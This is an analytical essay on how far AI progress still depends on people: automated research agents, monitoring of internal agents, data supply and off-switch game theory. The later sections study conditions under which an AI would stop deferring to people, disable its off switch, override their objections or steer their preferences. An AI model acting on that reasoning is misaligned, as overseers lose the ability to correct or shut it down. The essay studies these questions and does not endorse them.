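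In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods for a preference-prediction task, with two small Qwen models as teacher and student. Two human researchers on the team had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

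This does not show that weak supervision is nearly sufficient. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. People supervising a system better than themselves would have no such server. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly.

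### AI researchers with and without a score

Wen's agents had a numerical score to improve. Two further studies from 2026, both using Claude Opus 4.8, suggest that having such a score makes a large difference.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, saw its score on three to five tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers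 mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the AI closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scoring rule increased this handicap, because a method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test without damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is good evidence that AI agents can search through many methods cheaply when they can test what works, but it can't show that they would beat researchers who were also allowed to experiment.

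Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. But the agents in every run had read a survey of published research, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery built on a known technique. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding one more human idea to those already published, and people had chosen the faults and the tests in both sets of runs.

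Starting directions did help in Wen's study, where agents given different directions progressed faster and scored higher, while agents without them soon converged on a few similar ideas. The survey of published research may have made such directions unnecessary in Chen's experiment, though Chen's agents also used a newer model and worked on different problems.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They used two research papers that were not yet public, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data have changed in ways that make a model unreliable. For each paper, they gave the agent the central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for computing. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference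 submission.

The agents surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The authors still scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable, but the agents tested these on small or hand-picked data and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. Both agents then wrote papers that mostly reported negative findings, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

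AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that the agents were worse at acting on criticism than the AI reviewers were at producing it. But the AI reviewers might have rejected good papers too, and there is no way to tell from two bad ones.

This is evidence that an agent can do all the engineering in a project and still make poor decisions about what to investigate and when to change course. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, and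 the team planned further tests with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

Their experiment can't show how much human judgement would have added, because nobody steered the agents' research. A useful follow-up would give some agents an hour of an expert's advice each day and compare their papers with those of agents working alone. If the advised agents did much better, researchers could then test whether a stronger AI adviser would help as much.

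Other evidence also suggests that AI and human researchers make different decisions. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, gave AI systems acting as researchers a context comparable to the one human researchers had, and found that the systems often didn't make the same key decisions. The study scored the systems on how closely they matched what people did, so an AI that found a better approach would also score badly. Even so, combining human and AI judgement is most useful when the two make different mistakes, which is more likely if they make different decisions.

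## How much human input AI companies use, and whether the supply holds

AI companies constantly choose between paying people and paying for machines that might replace them, so their purchases show which human input is useful to them, but not whether it is necessary. A company may buy exam questions from chemists because nothing else works, or because chemists are cheaper for now than getting a model to write good questions. A company that stops buying one kind of input while its models keep improving provides better evidence, because it can't have needed a fresh supply.

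### What developers disclose and what they buy

Developers often name the kinds of data they use without giving amounts or specific sources. Anthropic says it runs a general-purpose web crawler that follows site owners' instructions and avoids password-protected pages. But the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, notes that the company's privacy documents don't clarify which sources it used for Claude 4.

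Figures for spending on data are even harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed what economists would need to know about AI development and found only minimal estimates of this spending. They suggest building partial estimates from the accounts of firms that sell training data, such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

These firms are large, though most public figures for them come from the press. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and rate training material, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write tasks and grade answers. Its investors valued it at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October, though these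 valuations reflect what they expect customers to pay for human work in the future, not what customers have already paid.

Some of the money now goes to training environments, such as a copy of a shopping site where an AI agent can practise placing orders. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A developer can reuse an environment, but a model learns nothing more from a task it already solves every time. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks, and it is unclear who will make them. SPADE's model wrote useful games for itself, though only with human documents to draw on.

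Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is actually progress in data, including better filtering of web text and expensive material for the later stages of training. They also cite earlier work which found that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They think better filtering was probably a one-time gain, but developers may be able to expand and automate the supply of material for later training. If so, the billion-dollar market for expert tasks could shrink quickly, and its present size is a poor guide to what AI will need in ten years.

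### How much AI research AI now does

People also contribute to AI by doing the research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

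- At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5 it finds the problem, decides what work to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

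The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of the measurement, but the exact figure deserves little weight. Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The models could overrate AI's contribution, and staff who expect Claude to do more may describe their work differently. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 also depends on judgement, because a "high-level prompt" may contain the one idea that made the task worth doing.

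Human supervision of these agents is already thin in places, and software does nearly all the routine checking. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, which passed about 50 to people. Researchers also watch the agents they start themselves, so human oversight extends beyond those 50 transcripts.

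OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher by agent use was spending over $600 a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

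An agent can run for hours and still fail, and OpenAI also looked at whether agents succeeded. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work.

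That figure can't show how many of the tasks needed help. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, or because brief advice saves an hour. But the figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded with more help.

Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This may be because the agents can't do this work or because OpenAI won't let them, and outsiders can't tell which. Some evidence suggests that models are improving at such decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made poor choices over six days, so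 a model that does well in such comparisons may still be unable to run a project.

Companies have often relied on asking their staff how much AI helps, which is worse evidence than either of these measures. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic drew on a survey of its employees. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR had shown this difficulty in a 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but self-reports are probably still unreliable.

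An outside assessor with access to internal records should do better, and METR has now tried this at Anthropic. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

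### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, and it means that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

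(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the growth rate of that efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

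They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that the third quantity is about 6.5, meaning that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough substitute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below 15%, so the loop does not yet seem to sustain itself, even using a self-reported gain that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely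 too high.

The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the top of that range, spread over 16 points, would be only about 4% a point. But the threshold could also be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is less than 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may have added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

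AI could still need people after crossing the threshold, because the condition holds the number of human researchers fixed rather than setting it to zero. For example, a laboratory could accelerate while every project still needed a person to approve it. Companies might also keep employing researchers after AI could do all the research at the same cost, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. So neither faster progress nor a large research staff shows whether the staff are necessary.

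The parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up matter more as it speeds up the rest. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times faster and the remainder takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. Suppose coding takes 80% of a project and human decisions and checks take 20%. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project finishes about 3.6 times as fast, and the human part takes up 71% of the time. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position has a strong incentive to automate review too, and how far it does so will depend on how much it trusts the AI reviewers.

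Cunningham and colleagues also think it more likely that AI will accelerate first in work that software can check easily, such as coding and mathematics. AI systems could then become very good at improving training algorithms without becoming equally good at work where success is hard to measure, because that work might depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. This matches the pattern in the self-training experiments.

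### Companies founded to need fewer people

The purpose of some new companies is to remove a particular kind of human input. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a system that learns mainly from its own experience, as he and Richard Sutton had advocated. Press reports in early 2026 put its first funding round at around a billion dollars.

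Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco company, wants to replace human researchers with AI. It launched with $650 million from backers including Greycroft and GV, according to NDTV. Its founders include Richard Socher, who created the chatbot platform You.com, the AI researcher Peter Norvig, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led work on self-improvement at Google DeepMind. Socher reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that come up with ideas, implement them and test them automatically. He does not apply it to a person asking one AI to improve another.

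The company's method draws on evolution, in which species keep adapting to one another. Rocktäschel's earlier work on "rainbow teaming" shows the idea on a small scale. One AI system searches for inputs that make another misbehave, the second improves, and the first must then find new weaknesses. Socher expects the company to release products in a matter of quarters, but the launch coverage reported no research results.

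The funding shows that experienced investors think these aims are plausible enough to bet on, but not that they are achievable. Founders with Silver's or Norvig's record could probably raise large sums for many other ideas. The best evidence for Silver's approach is still AlphaZero, which worked in games with fixed rules. Socher's plan also leaves a role for people. He says that once self-improvement works, humanity will have to decide how to use the computing power, for example by choosing which disease to cure first.

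Elon Musk has made a similar claim about an existing company, xAI, which makes the Grok models. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes him saying that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" there. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures support that trend. The article also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who points out that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next. He says that earlier attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems brought only minor gains.

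### When public text runs short

Demand for human input would matter less if the supply ran out. The best-known estimates of how much text is left come from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2022 they predicted that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 revision of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they estimated that the public web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, though the true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

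The forecast date moved later mainly because two assumptions had been too pessimistic. Carefully filtered web pages proved about as useful as books and other curated sources, which greatly increased the amount of text considered good enough for training. Models could also train on the same text several times and still learn from it.

Olmo 3's pretraining tokens amount to about 2% of the estimated stock. Commercial developers may use far more, but they rarely publish their token counts, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. Models have continued to improve, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Epoch index. They might have improved faster with more text, and their improvement doesn't show that they could have done without the text they used.

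In the forecast, "running out" means that one training run would use all the public text there is. That text would still be available for the next model, and developers could add private documents, recordings, synthetic data or practice in environments. They would no longer be able to improve a model simply by giving it more public writing, but human text could remain the foundation of every model.

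### AI-written text on the web

New web pages are a less reliable source of human writing than old ones. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 articles from a large public archive of the web and classified about half of those published around the end of 2024 as mostly machine-written. The share grew rapidly after ChatGPT appeared, then levelled off. Detectors sometimes mistake human writing for machine writing and vice versa, and such articles are only one part of the web, which also includes forums, code and reference works. The result is good evidence that a lot of new text is machine-written, but it doesn't show that half of developers' training data is machine-written.

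Developers would like to measure this for their own data before they spend money on training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test for a whole collection of text, using three measurements. One is the variety of its words, which tends to be lower in machine-written text. Another is how quickly rare phrases thin out. The last is how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is, since such models tend to agree more about machine-written text than about human text. The score is the distance between these measurements, *f*, and those of a reference sample of human writing:

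s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average of the measurements in the reference sample. The matrix Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together, so a difference counts for more if it is rare among human collections. The reference sample has to come from before AI writing was common, so old human text is valuable for comparison even to a developer who no longer wants to train on it.

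The score ranked test collections by how much machine-written text they contained, even when that text came from a family of models the test had not encountered. One practical weakness is that legal documents, clinical notes and code are naturally repetitive. Another is that a simple way of setting the threshold raised four times as many false alarms as intended, although a more careful way came close to the target. Removing too much suspicious text also risks discarding human writing.

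Myakala and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy they could attribute to the contamination. Their experiment was small and used text only one generation removed from people, so it is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds. Together with the results on model collapse, it suggests that some AI-written text in a training set is a manageable problem.

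They argue that keeping real data alongside synthetic data protects a model only if the developer can tell the two apart. This seems too strong, because a developer with a copy of the web from 2021 knows that almost all of it is human-written and can include it in every later training set. New text is harder to separate, but who wrote it is not quite what matters. A machine-written article about last week's flood may be accurate if it draws on a reporter who was there, while a person's essay may contain nothing new, so a count of AI-written pages does not measure how many new observations are reaching the web.

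### Questions people no longer ask in public

People have recorded practical knowledge on question-and-answer sites as they acquired it. On Stack Overflow, for example, programmers describe an error, others suggest fixes, and readers vote on what worked. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

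The quality of posts, as measured by votes, did not change significantly, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. This suggests that the decline was not limited to trivial questions. The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the fall, at least for programming questions in those first months.

AI developers may still get such material from their own chatbots' users. A programmer who would have posted a question on Stack Overflow now asks a chatbot, often pasting in the error message and reporting whether the suggested fix worked. The company that owns the chatbot may be able to train on that conversation, as OpenAI does with some of its users' conversations. So some of this human input has moved from a public site, where anyone could copy it, to a few companies. This is a serious loss for smaller AI developers and for other programmers. It may be a gain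 for the largest companies, although a chat log usually lacks the second opinion that a knowledgeable stranger would have added.

Something similar has happened inside OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding office hours, and fewer people posted in a main channel for technical help. OpenAI correctly reports this as the removal of a bottleneck, but it also means researchers have fewer occasions to learn from one another.

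### Who trains the next experts

If AI developers continue to need experts to write difficult tasks and check the results, someone has to train those experts. Anthropic raised this concern in a study of its own engineers and researchers, asking how they would maintain their technical expertise, collaboration and mentoring as Claude took on more of the work.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete a task with an unfamiliar software library, and half could use the assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster, and those who asked it to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The experiment shows that people can complete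 a task with AI but learn less from it. It covers only one short task and one quiz, so it can't show that people who learn their trade with AI become worse experts.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar turned this into an economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which everyone shares, and particular knowledge about the case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease usually behaves and what is different about this patient. Each kind makes the other more useful.

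A doctor who works hard to understand one patient mainly helps that patient, but she also learns a little about the disease, and some of that knowledge reaches other doctors. She has no reason to count this benefit to others when deciding how hard to work, so people already put in less effort than would be best for everyone.

When an AI gives good advice about a particular patient, the doctor has less reason to work the case out herself. Her immediate decision may be better, but she adds less to general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, she has less to combine with what she learns from a case, so studying cases becomes less rewarding and effort falls again. If people readily cut back their effort and the AI's accuracy is above a certain threshold, this can continue until general knowledge disappears, even though the AI's advice about particular cases remains good. Making the AI more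 accurate can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and they make this collapse less likely.

Unlike model collapse, which happens to the AI, this knowledge collapse happens to people. Because the AI is useful, they stop producing the knowledge their decisions depend on.

The mechanism is plausible, and the fall in activity on Stack Overflow is what we would expect to see in its early stages. But the model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how close any real profession is to the threshold. It also assumes that general knowledge comes only from human effort. An AI system that treats thousands of patients, compares the outcomes and publishes what it finds would add to that knowledge. If AI systems can do this well, human expertise could decline without leaving AI short of knowledge. If they can't, a company that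 relies on experts to check its models has a reason to care how the next generation of experts learns. But no single company has much incentive to pay for the training, because its competitors could hire the people it trained.

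## Whether an AI can do without people as the source of its goals

An AI that needed no expert to teach it or check its work might still need people to tell it what they want. It could learn from laboratory tests how well a cancer drug works, but whether a particular patient would accept a year of nausea for a better chance of recovery depends on her. If an AI is supposed to serve people, it seems it must keep consulting them, however able it becomes.

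Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, of King's Business School in London, apply this idea to jobs in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*. They expect AI to take over every job eventually, and they think the last will be "human feedback provider", someone who helps AI understand what people want and when they want it. In one of their examples, an AI works out how much salt to put in each mouthful of a meal to make the eater as healthy and happy as possible. It would have to keep running experiments on her to do this.

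They write that once a computer understands people completely, it can do anything people can do, and no jobs are left for people. So they think AI needs people as a source of information, but only until it has that information. However, asking people might stop being worth the trouble long before an AI understands them completely. Or people might keep changing, so that an AI never understands them completely.

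### When it pays to ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled an AI that has to decide whether to consult a person. The AI is considering an action worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, while the AI has only a belief about how likely each value is. Its sole aim is to get her as much value as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth *U*.
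- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the AI off, which is worth 0.

If the AI doesn't ask, it can act, which has an expected value of E[*U*], or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. The best it can expect is therefore max(E[*U*], 0). If it asks someone who knows *U* and correctly allows good actions and blocks bad ones, it can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. Asking is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every case.

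Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10. If the AI is 60% confident that it is good, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it is bad. The last column shows what happens if she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who errs 5% of the time |
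|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the AI is 99% confident, asking the person who sometimes errs does more harm than good, because she would block a good action more often than she would stop a bad one. Even asking a person who never errs adds only 0.1, so the AI shouldn't ask her if interrupting her would do more harm than that.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula for people who make mistakes. In this example, if *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − e). Asking is therefore better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the AI would be by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking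 a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

The result changes if the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. Suppose a good outcome is still worth 10 but a bad one is worth −1,000. At 99% confidence, acting is now worth −0.1, while asking the person who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.9. An AI that served people well would therefore stop asking about small, familiar choices before it stopped asking about dangerous ones.

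In the game, the AI can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn about *U* from those sources and then decide for itself. This limitation is important because real AI systems can also learn people's preferences from their writing, purchases and complaints.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied cases in which a person and an AI each know something the other doesn't. They proved that the AI can do as well as possible without ever deferring to the person if it already knows everything relevant that she knows, or if she can tell it everything she has observed. Consulting her is a way for the AI to get her information, and once it has that information, it can decide without her.

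An AI can sometimes do better by not asking, even when the person knows something it doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which one its code was written for. Code for the old system is worth 3 on that system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new system is worth 5 on that system but −5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code it has, so she blocks it whenever she has the old system, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, the average is 1.75, because she still blocks the new code on the old system but the old code now runs there.

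A confident AI may still be wrong about what someone wants. It could then treat her objections as mistakes, and by its own calculations it would be correct to override them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Designers could deliberately keep an AI unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

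Uncertainty about what a person wants may not be enough to make an AI ask, either. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that an AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases can prefer not to learn more, because new evidence might mislead it. It might then act without asking.

### Models that answer for people

To study how much an AI can learn about people without asking them, researchers have had language models answer surveys as if they were particular groups or individuals.

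Models predict fairly well how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, small enough to run on a laptop, that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 80.9%. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%, which suggests that much of this accuracy doesn't require a language model.

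Good overall accuracy can hide large errors about some groups. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Tan and colleagues simulated survey respondents in Singapore and found much lower accuracy for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 exaggerated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold. That model is old, but the same review also reports that when models categorised interviews, a job close to a rater's, their mistakes varied with the interviewee's gender, education and refugee status. A developer who replaced human raters with such a model could misjudge what some groups want without seeing much change in average accuracy.

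To serve an individual, an AI has to predict how she differs from the average of her group. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and repeated it two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict each person's first set of answers from different amounts of information about them.

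| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. But they didn't help predict choices in games played for real money, where the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The simulated players also behaved more rationally than the real ones. The failure in the games matters because an AI that is meant to act for people has to predict their choices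 as well as their opinions.

A prediction can also look accurate without reflecting anything about the individual. Suppose people rate a song 60 out of 100 on average and one listener rates it 70. A model that predicts 60 for everyone is only 10 points off for her, even though it uses no information about her. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore separated the average answer to each question from each person's deviation from it. In all four public data sets they reanalysed, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using a language model.

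Randomness in people's answers explains only part of this failure. In one data set, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning a model on human answers made it worse at predicting which person would give which answer, both in this data set and in another, although in the second it made the spread of simulated answers more realistic.

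The two studies probably got different results partly because they used different questions. In the reanalysis, the models recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences on questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the other questions. A person's view on one political subject often helps predict their view on another, and the General Social Survey includes many political questions. Park and colleagues also used long interviews and a newer model.

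Better AI could probably do more with the same information. Ahn and colleagues applied a standard statistical method to the records from which the language models' descriptions of people came, and it explained two to three times as much of those people's deviations as the models did. The method had the advantage of also learning from other people's answers to the same question, but a company with millions of users would have that advantage too.

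On this evidence, asking people is still more accurate than simulating them. On the General Social Survey, the gap was about seven percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and about four for a model that Park and colleagues had fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how burdensome it is and how harmful a wrong guess would be, as in the off-switch game. An AI can also store people's earlier answers, which were a much better guide than any description of those people. But the stored answers are still human input, and they remain useful only while people stay the same.

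### People who change their minds

Suppose an AI is 99% sure what someone wants, and each month there is a 2% chance that her preference reverses. Without new information, its confidence should fall to about 97% after one month, 95% after two and 93% after three. By the third month the AI is more likely to be wrong than a person who errs 5% of the time, so in the example with +10 and −10, asking her again has the better expected result. How often the AI has to ask depends on how quickly her preference changes, and greater ability helps only if the AI can observe or predict the change some other way.

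Some of that change will be a response to AI. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers wrongly treat the world as fixed while a system learns about it. For example, students change how they study when they have AI tutors, and voters may stay at home because their side is forecast to win. A model fitted to how people behaved before an AI was introduced can therefore become wrong because the AI is in use.

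Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a better AI would predict these reactions too. No past data exist on how people respond to an AI more capable than any before it. People who know that a system is predicting them may react to the prediction. And too many people, organisations and other AI systems are adapting to one another for any system to work out every combination.

These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they don't show that the AI would have to ask anyone anything. It could correct its predictions by watching what people do. It would still need to keep getting information from people, but being watched gives them no say in how the AI uses that information.

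Watching people helps an AI less when its own choice determines what they will want. Suppose an AI planning a city can build a network of either cycle paths or wide roads, and it correctly predicts that in ten years most residents will prefer whichever it built. It can't decide between the plans from those future preferences alone, even if it knows everything about them. An AI rewarded for satisfying people would also have a reason to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Neth raises this possibility for the off-switch game, where the AI's proposal might change what the person wants, and notes that an AI could do this even if it always let people switch it off.

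### Why predicting consent is different from having it

If an AI could predict every ballot in an election, officials could cancel the vote and announce the predicted result. The same candidate would take office, but nobody would have voted for her. A ballot records a voter's preference, and casting it also helps give someone the right to govern. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts a customer would approve a payment still needs her instruction to make it.

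In the off-switch game, a person's permission matters only as evidence about *U*. The simplest way to model permission as mattering in itself is to subtract an amount *c* whenever the AI acts without it. In the original example, if the AI is 99% confident that the action is good, acting is then worth 9.8 − *c* and asking a person who errs 5% of the time is still worth 9.4, so the AI should ask if *c* is more than 0.4. If it is certain, acting is worth 10 − *c* and asking 9.5, so it should ask if *c* is more than 0.5. With a large enough *c*, the AI has a reason to ask however much it knows.

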